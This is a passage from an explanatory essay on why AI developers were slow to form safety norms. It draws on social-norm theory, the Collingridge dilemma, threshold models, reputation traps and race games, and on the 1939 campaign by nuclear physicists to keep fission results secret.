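# Why AI developers were slow to adopt safety norms while the technology seemed far off

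## What a safety norm is, and why its timing matters

A safety norm is an informal rule that people building a risky technology use to restrain one another. In artificial intelligence (AI), the warnings came long before any such rules. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces the worry from Good's paper through decades of speculation to the research institutes of the 2000s and the experimental work that followed. Much of the later discussion concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. For a long time, few of these warnings changed how AI researchers worked. To explain why, and to see what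 has helped safety norms take hold elsewhere, we need to understand how the timing of efforts to establish them matters.

### The two expectations behind a norm

Suppose a research team finds a method that lets an AI system break into computer networks at a fraction of the usual cost. Publishing it would earn the team credit but also give criminals the method. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues urged researchers to let the prospect of misuse shape their norms, and proposed assessing risks before publication in areas of special concern. If the team decides to keep the method to itself, whether it is following a norm depends on its reasons.

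In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) defines a social norm by what people know, prefer and expect of each other. A rule is a social norm in a population if a sufficiently large part of that population knows that the rule exists and applies to a certain type of situation, and prefers to obey it in those situations provided that two conditions hold. They must believe that enough others obey the rule (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to obey it too (a normative expectation). Some people obey only if they also think that someone may reward or punish them. A safety norm is therefore a rule about risk that members of a community follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches.

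The conditional preference matters most. Two laboratories might find the same attack method, and each would have to publish or withhold it without knowing what the other will do. Bicchieri uses a standard prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, although both would do better if both cooperated. Her payoffs and rankings apply to the laboratories as follows.

| What the laboratories do | Payoff to the first | Its ranking if it cares only about its own gain | Its ranking if it follows the norm |
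|---|---|---|---|
| Both withhold | 3 | 2nd | 1st |
| Only the first publishes | 4 | 1st | 3rd |
| Both publish | 1 | 3rd | 2nd |
| Only the first withholds | 0 | 4th | 4th |

A laboratory that cares only about its own gain will publish regardless of what its rival does. A norm follower does best by matching its rival, so its decision to publish or withhold depends on what it expects the rival to do, even if its own values stay the same.

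This is why a private opinion, however common, is not a norm. Bicchieri recounts a study in Oregon in the early 1970s in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when many people hold a view and each wrongly believes that few others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) adds that people's beliefs about what others think is right often affect their behaviour when their own beliefs about what is right do not. A hundred AI researchers might each think that the attack method should stay secret and still publish it, because they have no reason to suppose that the others agree.

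A published principle is not enough either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) summarises where AI researchers across the world agree about which safety research matters most. This agreement is useful to governments and funders, but a team cannot learn from it alone what its rivals will do with a dangerous result, or how colleagues will treat anyone who releases one.

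Laws, unlike norms, carry formal penalties. The penalties for breaking a norm range from gossip to ostracism, and some norms have none. A legislature can amend a law, but there is no simple way to change a norm on purpose, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A norm can also contradict the law. Bicchieri describes a culture where bribery is widespread and tolerated, even though the law forbids bribing officials and many people personally condemn corruption.

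Under her definition, a rule can be a norm in a population that is not currently following it, as long as enough people would follow it if they expected enough others to do so. Each person has a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will act too, and people differ both in their thresholds and in their guesses about what everyone else will do. So if nobody in a field withholds anything, the researchers may not care about the risk or may be waiting for one another, and their behaviour would look the same in either case.

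### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can still steer a technology while it is young, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

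Collingridge gave several explanations for the slowness. Other technologies and institutions come to depend on the new one, which he called entrenchment. Competing firms and states improve the established design and stop looking at alternatives. Experts with a stake in the technology shield it from criticism. Mistakes in large, capital-intensive projects with long lead times also take a long time to correct. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out, against more fatalistic readings, that he did not consider control hopeless. He advised keeping several technical options open and preferring technologies whose errors people can discover quickly and repair cheaply.

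Writers on AI have adopted the dilemma largely unchanged. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) restates it for AI governance: early action is easy but uncertain, while delay clarifies the risks but makes them harder to deal with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma" and adds that hasty action can entrench measures that do not work. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues, by contrast, that where harms spread quickly through connected systems, even a well-informed intervention may achieve nothing if it comes late, so the case for intervening forcefully can weaken as knowledge improves.

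The main objection to the dilemma is that history does not always fit it. Early control is sometimes hard and late control sometimes succeeds, and *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, gives examples of both. Coal-fired power was deeply entrenched, yet the estimated number of Americans who died each year from respiratory illness caused by it fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened. Regulators already understood how the pollutants caused harm. New technologies can also pose familiar risks, and in those cases ignorance is not what holds regulators back.

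Scientific research is the opposite case, in which the dangers are poorly understood but the work is easy to control. Public funders can attach conditions to grants, and researchers often belong to small networks whose members know one another. In the 1970s, biologists accepted a pause in their work on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, when nobody knew how large the danger was.

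AI does not fit either of these favourable patterns well. *Social Control of Technological Risks* places it among the "weakly defined" technologies, where a single name covers many different activities. A rule based on the name will restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work, and developers can avoid a fixed boundary with small technical changes. Early control of AI may therefore never have been as easy as the dilemma assumes. Past successes with late control are also only partly reassuring, because late control works when the damage is gradual and reversible. The article acknowledges this, and also that the research cases that ended well may have done so by luck.

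Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, note that the dilemma treats control as something that outsiders, such as politicians, exercise over a technology, and that Collingridge left "early" and "late" vague. With a safety norm, the developers themselves exercise control, which changes the timing problem. People form empirical expectations mainly by watching what others do over a long period. While AGI was remote, nobody had a dangerous AGI result to withhold, so nobody could observe anyone else withholding one. A pledge of restraint would have required little sacrifice, so colleagues could have learned little from it about what its makers would do under pressure. Once the occasions for restraint arrive, expectations can form around real conduct, but by then holding back may mean giving up revenue or a lead over a rival. A late norm may still take hold, since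 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites studies in which new norms formed quickly among complete strangers and old ones collapsed abruptly.

AI has moved some way from the first of these conditions towards the second. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues cited a survey in which most AI researchers thought it more likely than not that machines would outperform people at every task surveyed within fifty years. *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* (Nathan and Hyams, 2022) cited a median forecast of 2061. By late 2026 some leading developers were saying AGI was possible within a few years, while other experts still expected it to take decades.

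### The communities that build AI

A norm holds within a particular community, and AI has several communities of builders. Conference researchers, who work in universities and companies, publish papers and review each other's. Company laboratories build the largest systems and keep much of what they learn private. Open-source developers release code and trained models for anyone to copy and modify. People can move between these communities or belong to two at once, but the habits and rewards differ enough that a rule that works in one may fail in another.

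A norm of withholding dangerous methods works differently among conference researchers, companies and open-source developers. Conference researchers need publications to get jobs and build reputations, so following the norm can hurt their careers. But reviewers see what their colleagues submit, and a conference can refuse a paper, which makes it a gatekeeper, a body that can make compliance a condition of access. A company may withhold the same method simply to keep it from competitors, so its silence is weak evidence of a norm, and outsiders have trouble telling whether it complied. Bicchieri observes that where people can hide violations, they may support a norm publicly and often break it in private. Open-source developers expect one another to share, and one developer who releases the method can undo everyone else's restraint, because nobody can recall a file once others have copied it.

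One hypothesis in the literature on norms is that cooperative rules arise in close-knit groups, where people meet repeatedly and can reciprocate one another's behavior. If that is right, such rules are less likely to develop in a field that grows quickly and fills with newcomers, whatever its members believe about the risks.

Interviews by Nathan and Hyams provide some direct evidence that norms do not spread from one research community to another. They spoke to fifteen researchers and technologists, about half of them in AI and half in biotechnology. One, who had watched rules develop around DNA synthesis and had absorbed them, was "amazed" to find none in the neighbouring field of protein design. A computer scientist said that colleagues developing AGI knew somebody would have to create institutions to control it, but thought of this as "somebody else's job". Nathan and Hyams use the term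 "Collingridge misalignment" for this pattern, in which the scientists able to steer a technology disregard their influence over it, while those who worry about its governance tend to work in neighbouring fields. The sample is small, and four fifths of the participants worked in the United States, so the interviews show that such attitudes exist but not how common they are.

### From a warning to a norm

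An early warning becomes a working norm only after developers hear it, believe it, voice it in public, and act on it even when that means giving something up. The process can fail at any of these four steps. The warning may circulate among philosophers and never reach the people writing the code. Developers may hear it and find it implausible, or think it applies only to some other group's work. They may believe it but keep quiet to protect their standing, so their colleagues don't learn what they would approve or condemn. Or they may speak up without changing anything they do.

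The last two steps correspond to the two expectations. Public statements give people reason to think that others would disapprove of a breach, and seeing others make sacrifices to follow the norm gives them reason to think that others will comply. The sacrifice matters because developers who give up nothing may be showing restraint only because it suits them, as when a company withholds a method it wanted to keep secret anyway. The steps need not come in order. A conference that requires risk assessments can produce the conduct before the belief, though researchers who comply only to get a paper accepted may stop once the requirement is removed.

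No single kind of evidence covers all four steps. Cases from other technologies show whole sequences from warning to outcome, but they are few, and historians tend to choose the famous ones. Documents from the AI community record only what people were willing to write down, so they leave out most private doubt. Interviews recover some of that doubt from small samples. Surveys of researchers and the public reach many more people, but stated attitudes do not reliably predict conduct. In a 1934 study, the sociologist Richard LaPiere found widespread anti-Chinese attitudes in the United States alongside tolerant behaviour towards the Chinese. Experiments can isolate a cause, but researchers rarely run them on technologies that do not yet exist, as *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) points out, and results from existing technologies may not carry over. The rules that conferences and companies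 have adopted show what they promised, but often do not show whether anyone gave something up to keep the promise. Theory can connect these observations, although several theories may explain the same silence equally well.

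## Theories of why a field ignores a distant risk

People in a field may hear a warning and still not act on it, for several reasons. They may give little weight to harms that are decades away, or wait for one another to speak first. They may also fear damaging their reputations or falling behind a rival. These explanations make different predictions about what researchers will say anonymously, what will happen when a prestigious institution takes up the topic, and how developers will behave as the technology gets closer.

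### Distance in time

The simplest explanation is that people care less about a harm the further off it is. Economists express this with a discount rate. At 5% a year, a harm t years away counts for 1/1.05^t of its full size. Suppose that spending $20 million today would certainly prevent $100 million of damage. That damage counts for about $78 million if it is 5 years away, but only about $14 million if it is 40 years away. The precaution is worth its cost only if the damage is less than about 33 years away.

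An AI researcher who expected AGI in forty years could believe a warning and still set it aside. Few researchers would calculate how much weight to give a harm that far off, but anyone who expects to retire before it arrives has a similar reason to leave it to somebody else.

If discounting alone explained the neglect, concern would grow slowly, by about 5% a year, as the harm came closer. It would jump only when people changed their forecasts. A researcher who stops expecting AGI in forty years and starts expecting it in five should give the same harm about five and a half times as much weight. Researchers with short forecasts should also worry more than colleagues who have longer ones but otherwise agree with them.

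Discounting is less convincing as a reason to ignore a catastrophe. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the more disastrous a failure could be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit for a risk to the whole species. Discounting over forty years would loosen that limit only about sevenfold, to one in 1.4 million. A researcher who gave such a catastrophe even a 1% chance could not dismiss it merely because it was distant. Many philosophers also deny that a death matters less because it happens later.

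A better argument for waiting is that early effort may be wasted. At 5% interest, $14 million grows to about $100 million in forty years, and by then people will know more about how to spend it. This is a good reason to postpone a precaution only if people can put it in place quickly. If it takes twenty years to learn how to control a system, researchers who start when the system is five years away will finish fifteen years after it arrives. Safety norms may also need an early start, because the expectations behind them take time to form.

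### Waiting for others to speak

Researchers who take a warning seriously may still keep quiet until others speak. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled choices in which the costs and benefits of acting depend on how many others act. His main example was a riot, where each person's chance of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but he meant the model to cover strikes, voting and the spread of new technologies too. A person's threshold is the point at which enough others have joined that the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs.

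Suppose each of 100 AI researchers will voice concern in public only after a certain number of others have. One has a threshold of 0 and will speak even if nobody else does, another has a threshold of 1, another has a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. The first researcher speaks, which prompts the second, and hearing both prompts the third, until all 100 have spoken. If the second researcher's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first would still speak, but nobody would join her. A journalist might describe a worried field in the first case and a complacent field with one dissenter in the second, although 99 of the 100 researchers are the same.

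Let F(x) be the share of researchers with thresholds of x or less, and let r(t) be the share who are speaking at time t. In the model, r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops when F(r) = r. In the altered field, only 1% of researchers have a threshold of 1% or less, so the process stops at 1%.

Average opinion is a poor guide to what a field will do. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a group in which everyone has a threshold of 1, meaning that each person will act once one other person has. Nobody will go first, so nothing happens. Granovetter's original group is far less eager, with members needing an average of 49.5 others to act before them, yet everyone in it ends up acting. Job security also matters. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for joining a strike than teachers with it. By the same reasoning,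 doctoral students should wait longer than professors before criticising the direction of their field.

Real people don't follow thresholds this strictly. Macy and Evtushenko reran the model with thresholds that affected how likely a person was to act but didn't determine whether they did. In one version, a researcher who wants to hear two others speak first, and has heard only one, still has about a 45% chance of speaking in each round, so the chain can continue despite the missing person. They found that a little randomness made the outcome depend less on exactly who was in the group. It could also start a cascade in a group that had too few people willing to start one. Both effects were stronger in larger groups.

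One missing person is therefore unlikely to explain decades of silence in a field of thousands. A wide gap between thresholds is a more plausible explanation. Suppose ten researchers in a hundred will speak regardless, and the other ninety each want to hear forty people speak first. With the same amount of randomness, each of the ninety has roughly a one in 400 chance of speaking in a given round, so the number speaking can stay near ten for a long time. Someone could close the gap by collecting thirty more signatures privately and publishing them together. Open letters may work partly this way, and researchers have since run laboratory tests of how large a minority must be to change a group's behavior.

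Researchers could all know that their colleagues were worried and still be unwilling to speak first. Pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what their peers privately think, makes the silence harder to break. Researchers who hear nobody voice concern may conclude that nobody is concerned. They then expect disapproval if they speak, so they wait for more colleagues to speak first, and their own silence misleads others.

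The two problems need different remedies. Publishing an anonymous survey would correct the mistaken beliefs, but it would do little for a junior researcher who already knows that his colleagues agree with him and fears being first. Respondents would have to give both their own view and a guess about everyone else's, as landlords did in the Oregon study. If the anonymous answers showed that few researchers were worried, neither thresholds nor pluralistic ignorance would explain much, because there would be little hidden concern.

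The theory's weakness is that it can fit almost any outcome after the fact, because nobody can observe a threshold directly. As Macy and Evtushenko point out, the 1978 article did not test the model against data. Granovetter took people's thresholds as given and left others to explain why some are so high.

### The cost to a reputation

One possible reason is that raising a subject can damage a researcher's standing. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), the sociologist Thomas Gieryn treated the line between science and non-science as a practical problem for scientists, and used the term "boundary work" for their efforts to place some claims or people outside real science. This work helps scientists gain intellectual authority and careers, deny both to "pseudoscientists", and protect research from political interference. Warnings about AGI could weaken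 a young field's authority because they resembled science fiction, and they gave politicians a reason to interfere.

Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, argues that a subject considered disreputable can fall into what he calls a reputation trap. Outsiders will not examine the subject for fear of losing their own standing, while the people already working on it have so little standing that nobody listens to their evidence. Price also describes a "meta trap", because anyone who asks whether scientists dismiss such subjects too quickly risks looking gullible as well.

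His main example is cold fusion. In 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a news conference that they had found evidence of nuclear fusion in palladium electrodes loaded with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Many groups tried to reproduce the result, and most failed. *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026) reports that within months scientists regarded the claims as disreputable as well as false.

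The stigma around cold fusion then reinforced itself. Messinger and colleagues draw on a 1994 essay by David Goodstein, a Caltech physicist with friends on both sides. Refereed journals almost never published papers on cold fusion, so outsiders did not criticise the work properly. Cold fusion researchers felt besieged and accepted each other's results at face value. "In these circumstances, crackpots flourish," Goodstein wrote, and the crackpots gave everyone else more reason to stay away. In 1993 he watched his friend Francesco Scaramuzzi tell physicists at the University of Rome about new experiments that seemed to answer the main criticisms. They listened politely but, in Goodstein's view, came away only regretting that such a fine scientist had not given up his obsession.

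Price complains that scientists set the same bar for every claim, however much harm would come from wrongly rejecting it. He relies on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who notes that an emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In 1989 a US Department of Energy panel reported that it had found no convincing evidence that cold fusion would yield useful energy. Messinger and colleagues reply that, with a new source of clean energy at stake, the panel should have asked for convincing evidence that there was nothing to find. Their criticism is a little hard on the panel, which did support modest funding for careful experiments. It applies better to David Lindley, an editor at *Nature*, who wondered in print in 1990 whether "unrestrained mockery" would have ended cold fusion sooner.

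Price had AI and other technological dangers in mind too. In 2012 he was planning the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the astronomer Martin Rees and the programmer Jaan Tallinn, and he told Rees that people saw some of its subjects as "a bit flakey". Rees answered that this was why the project mattered. They decided to use Cambridge's name to make the neglected risks respectable enough for others to study. When a *Nature* editorial in 2023 told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", Price objected that the burden of proof should fall on those who wanted to set the danger aside, because wrongly dismissing it would do far more harm than wrongly taking it seriously.

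Fields do need filters against bad claims, because nobody has time to investigate everything. Price accepts that far more fringe proposals have failed than succeeded. Cold fusion is an awkward example for him. *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), Why Evolution Is True's reply to one of his essays, pointed out that nobody had detected the gamma rays that fusion ought to produce, so scientists had a reason for doubt that had nothing to do with reputation. In 2015 Price was encouraged by reports about a reactor built by the engineer Andrea Rossi. Rossi's backers later refused to pay the $89 million success fee he claimed, and he sued them and then settled. A team funded by Google reported in 2019 that it had found no evidence of cold fusion. *Gatekeeping* acknowledges that some of its authors work in the field, so they have a stake in rehabilitating it. The case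 shows how stigma can keep people from investigating a claim, whether or not the claim is true.

Price treats a false alarm as a little time and money spent on a dead end, but a field that lowers its bar for investigating warnings will face many false alarms, and the time and money add up. If one warning in a thousand is sound and each takes a researcher a year to check, finding the sound one takes a thousand years of work. That is worthwhile if it prevents a catastrophe, but not if it prevents a nuisance. With a lower bar, people who exaggerate a danger would also get more attention than people who describe it accurately. A sensible filter would require little evidence for a brief examination and much more for belief.

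If worry about reputation holds a field back, outsiders and eminent people with secure jobs should raise the subject before ambitious mid-career researchers do. Attention should also follow prestige, even when the evidence has hardly changed. Cold fusion gives some support for this. Messinger and colleagues report that it has recently received government funding in the United States and the European Union, despite Google's negative result. But the need for clean energy had also grown, so prestige may not be the reason.

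People in good standing can also be ignored. In January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets for the space shuttle *Challenger*, argued for hours that it was too cold to launch safely. They had designed the seals they expected to fail, and the danger was hours away. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. The shuttle exploded after launch, killing all seven crew members. Price uses the case to show that people with interests at stake may disparage whoever warns them. Pressure to keep to a schedule can explain what happened, whereas the distance of the risk or the strangeness of the subject cannot.

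### Fear of losing to a rival

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that competition can lead AI companies to spend less on safety than they themselves would like. All three worked at OpenAI, a leading AI developer, when they wrote the paper. When the first company to market gets the largest reward, a company may lose it by taking the time to test a system and study its effects, or by delaying its release.

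In a game that illustrates the problem, two developers each choose to be cautious or careless without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below are one developer's payoffs.

| | The other is cautious | The other is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 0 |
| Careless | 3 | 2 |

If both developers are cautious, they get 4 each, the best result for either of them. A developer who is cautious alone loses the market and gets 0. One who is careless alone gets 3, and if both are careless they get 2 each. Let p be the probability that the other developer will be cautious. Caution is then worth 4p on average, and carelessness is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Caution is the better choice when 4p > p + 2, or p > 2/3.

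Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, neither developer would want to break an agreement to be cautious. But if each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will be cautious, both will be careless, and each will get half of what they would have had if both had been cautious.

Askell and colleagues give a general condition for any game of this form and derive from it five factors that favour cooperation. One is trust, meaning a higher estimate of p. The other four change the payoffs, and each lowers the value of p at which caution becomes worthwhile. In the example, a one-point change in any of the four payoffs lowers that threshold from 2/3 to 1/2.

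| Factor | Change in the example | What might bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Both cautious: 4 becomes 5 | Customers pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | Cautious alone: 0 becomes 1 | Joint research makes safety cheaper |
| Low advantage | Careless alone: 3 becomes 2 | Courts make the careless developer pay for harm |
| Shared downside | Both careless: 2 becomes 1 | Regulators fine both developers |

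Some measures do two of these things at once. A fine of one point for any careless developer reduces the 3 to 2 and the 2 to 1, and caution is then the better choice as long as p is above 1/3. This may be why drug companies, which also benefit from speed, are not in a general race to the bottom. Askell and colleagues suggest that regulation, liability and market pressure already make these companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. AI companies face weaker pressure because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex system is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and future generations cannot punish a company that has harmed them.

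The paper recommends four ways to encourage caution. Developers and others can correct mistaken beliefs, including the belief that rivals do not care about safety. That mistake, a form of pluralistic ignorance, can be enough to make both sides careless when each would have preferred caution. Companies can collaborate on shared research problems, as far as competition law allows. They can gradually open more of their work to outside scrutiny, so that neither side risks much before seeing whether the other responds. Governments, customers and other companies can reward those that keep to high standards and penalise those that do not. A company that visibly trusts its rival becomes easier to trust, so trust tends to build on itself, but suspicion grows in the same way.

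The two-developer game makes cooperation look easier than it would be among more developers. Suppose a company has four rivals, any one of which can spoil the result by being careless. If each is 90% likely to be cautious, independently of the others, the chance that all four will be is about 66%, just below the level at which caution is worthwhile. Close competition also discourages caution, because a small saving on safety may be enough to take the lead. If the payoff for being careless alone were 5 instead of 3, caution would never be worthwhile, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

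In other respects the model is too pessimistic, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge. Companies deal with each other repeatedly, so they can reward caution and retaliate against carelessness. The first company into a market does not always win, and companies can care about more than profit. The model also treats caution as all or nothing and assumes that each company can see what the others have done. In practice, a company may be careless without realising it, or keep an agreement but be unable to prove it.

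Discounting and competition should have opposite effects on caution as AGI comes closer. A developer who discounts the future should take AGI's dangers more seriously. A developer caught in a race should find it harder to act on that concern, because the prize is larger and it has more to lose from a delay. Very fast progress would also leave companies fewer chances to reward or punish a rival, making the race more like a game played only once. A field could therefore become more worried and less careful at the same time. A race to build AGI can explain little of the silence about its dangers in the decades when nobody was close to building it, although researchers were already competing for grants and publications.

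### Rules from outside

If developers cannot trust each other, an outsider can change their incentives. In *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017), Seth Baum calls this an extrinsic measure. Extrinsic measures constrain or reward developers whether or not they want to be careful, and generally require some way to detect and punish violations. Intrinsic measures make developers want to be careful, for example by encouraging social norms within the field, choosing messengers whom developers respect, presenting safety in a way that appeals to them, and stigmatizing harmful work. Baum thought that earlier writers had concentrated on extrinsic measures, and argued that intrinsic ones matter at least as much.

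One of Baum's reasons is that people react to being told what to do. Laws that require dog owners to clean up after their dogs generally succeed, although the authorities rarely enforce them. This is probably because owners learn from the law what their neighbours expect, and the neighbours then enforce it. By contrast, Baum mentions the belief that a constitutional ban on burning the American flag would increase flag burning by making it a protest against censorship.

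A rule about AI could backfire in a similar way. If a government forbade open-source developers to release a certain kind of model, some who had no interest in that model might release one to defend the principle of sharing. A strict rule might also persuade developers that safety was now the regulator's responsibility. Askell and colleagues raise the more practical problem that AI companies can move to another country, so national rules may lead governments to compete for them. The threat of regulation can still be useful, because it gives companies a reason to restrain themselves before a government does.

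Stigma is the least predictable of Baum's intrinsic measures. Like the reputation trap, it makes people avoid anything that might damage their standing. If AI developers look down on careless work, some will be more careful, but others will hide their accidents, which will make it harder for the field to learn from them. The effect of stigma also depends on who is criticising. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, described AI experts as divided between "presentists", who wanted attention on the effects of existing AI, and "futurists", who wanted it on the long term. A warning from one camp may look to the other like an attempt to draw attention away from its own concerns.

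Baum drew on subjects such as environmental protection because, as he acknowledged, there had been little research on how to promote beneficial AI. The comparison has limits. Inspectors can measure a factory's emissions, but experts disagree about how to tell whether an AI system is dangerous. A factory that halves its emissions does some good even if its neighbours do nothing, whereas restraint over an open-source model can fail with a single release. Neighbours can see what dog owners do, but not what happens inside a company laboratory. The flag-burning example is only a prediction of what a ban would do. These examples give good reason to expect that developers' reactions will affect whether a rule works, but they are not enough to predict how AI developers will react. Baum argued that people who want to promote beneficial AI would have to study the social psychology of AI researchers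 to learn that.

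## Two cases in which scientists restrained their own work

Scientists have occasionally withheld results or stopped experiments because they feared the consequences. People who hope for safety norms in AI often cite two cases. In 1939 and 1940, nuclear physicists tried to keep research on chain reactions out of print, and at first they failed. In 1974, biologists paused some of their work on recombinant DNA and then wrote rules for resuming it. In both fields, people had worried about the technology before anyone could make it work, so we can ask how close it was to working when scientists began to comply with calls for restraint.

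### A patent on a reaction nobody had found

Physicists had talked about atomic explosives for decades. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects many examples, beginning with the chemist Frederick Soddy, who in 1903 called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives". H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, said in 1933 that anyone who expected to use atomic energy with existing means and knowledge was "talking moonshine". He had good reason to say this, because when his colleagues fired protons at lithium, so few hit a nucleus that the machine used far more energy than the reactions released.

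Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from Germany to England, thought of a way around this later that year. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If a nucleus that absorbed one neutron released two, those two could hit two more nuclei and release four, and so on. After eighty doublings, about 10^24 nuclei would be reacting, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. If each reaction caused, on average, less than one more, the process would die out.

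Szilard patented the idea in 1934 and wanted the British government to keep it secret. The War Office turned him down. According to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*, the Admiralty accepted the patent in February 1936 after Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, wrote in support. Szilard had warned that the process might lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones.

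Historians disagree about what Szilard hoped to achieve with the patent. Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), which draws on private papers and interviews, treats it as an attempt to control how others used the work. In Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, says he thinks Szilard wanted the British military to take enough interest to pay for research. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a longer study by Grace for an AI safety institute, concludes that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention.

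In 1935 Szilard also tried to persuade his fellow physicists to share dangerous results only with nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He told Lindemann that many people would think action "premature" until it was too late.

The leading British physicists were cool towards Szilard. They thought his reaction would not work, suspected he was after money because he had a patent, and thought secrecy had no place in science. They were right about the physics. Szilard had no evidence that any nucleus behaved as he needed, and his patent relied partly on clusters of bound neutrons that nobody had observed. Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable at the time to regard him as something of a crank.

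Szilard's colleagues distrusted his motives, which fits the idea that reputation keeps scientists from examining a warning, but they would have had grounds to dismiss him even if they had trusted his motives. Although his warning was right about the danger, nearly all its details were wrong. Even a physicist who fully believed it would have had to do very little in practice, because he had no result to withhold.

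### The campaign of 1939

At the end of 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained what had happened. Szilard, who had moved to New York, heard of this in January 1939. He had been thinking about chain reactions for five years and quickly saw that fission might be the reaction he needed, but no one yet knew how many neutrons it released.

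Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had just arrived from Fascist Italy. When Szilard suggested keeping the work secret, Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both had wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

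On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that scientists in New York might decide to stop publishing on the subject, and that he would send a cable if they did. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission research and did not mention secrecy, so the French had good reason to expect Fermi to publish. No cable came, and in March the French published their evidence that fission releases neutrons.

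Fermi, Szilard and others at Columbia had independently found the same thing and estimated about two neutrons per fission. That estimate made a chain reaction seem barely possible, because some neutrons escape or are absorbed without causing fission. If half were lost this way, two neutrons per fission would leave one, just enough to sustain the reaction, whereas three would leave one and a half, and the reaction would grow.

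German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, but the Columbia physicists still sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the next day. Three days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, urged Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, and a long argument did not change his mind, but he said that this was a democracy and he would go along with the majority. He asked the journal to delay publication.

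When the French paper reached New York, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He also argued that the French would eventually have to agree to withhold their results, because otherwise the Americans could read French findings without sharing their own. George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, agreed to decide whether to publish, but took some time to do so.

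On 31 March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a detailed plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Scientists could therefore comply without losing credit for their discoveries or access to other people's results.

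Support grew quickly. The prominent British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft agreed to help, as did a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington. The organisers also brought in John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all important American physics papers and could hold them back. Niels Bohr, who was visiting the United States, doubted that a bomb was possible or that secrecy would work, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait before publishing. But the support was conditional. Eugene Wigner, another of Szilard's friends, warned a colleague in Britain that Americans knew they might lose out if they withheld their work while scientists elsewhere published.

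Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski discussed the proposal at length. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy on principle. All three could hardly believe that every laboratory would honour an unprecedented pact when, as far as they knew, its only promoters were two refugees on the edge of Columbia's scientific community. Weart thinks they might have found it more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. If someone else published first, they might also struggle to raise money for research on nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They also doubted that private manuscripts would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union.

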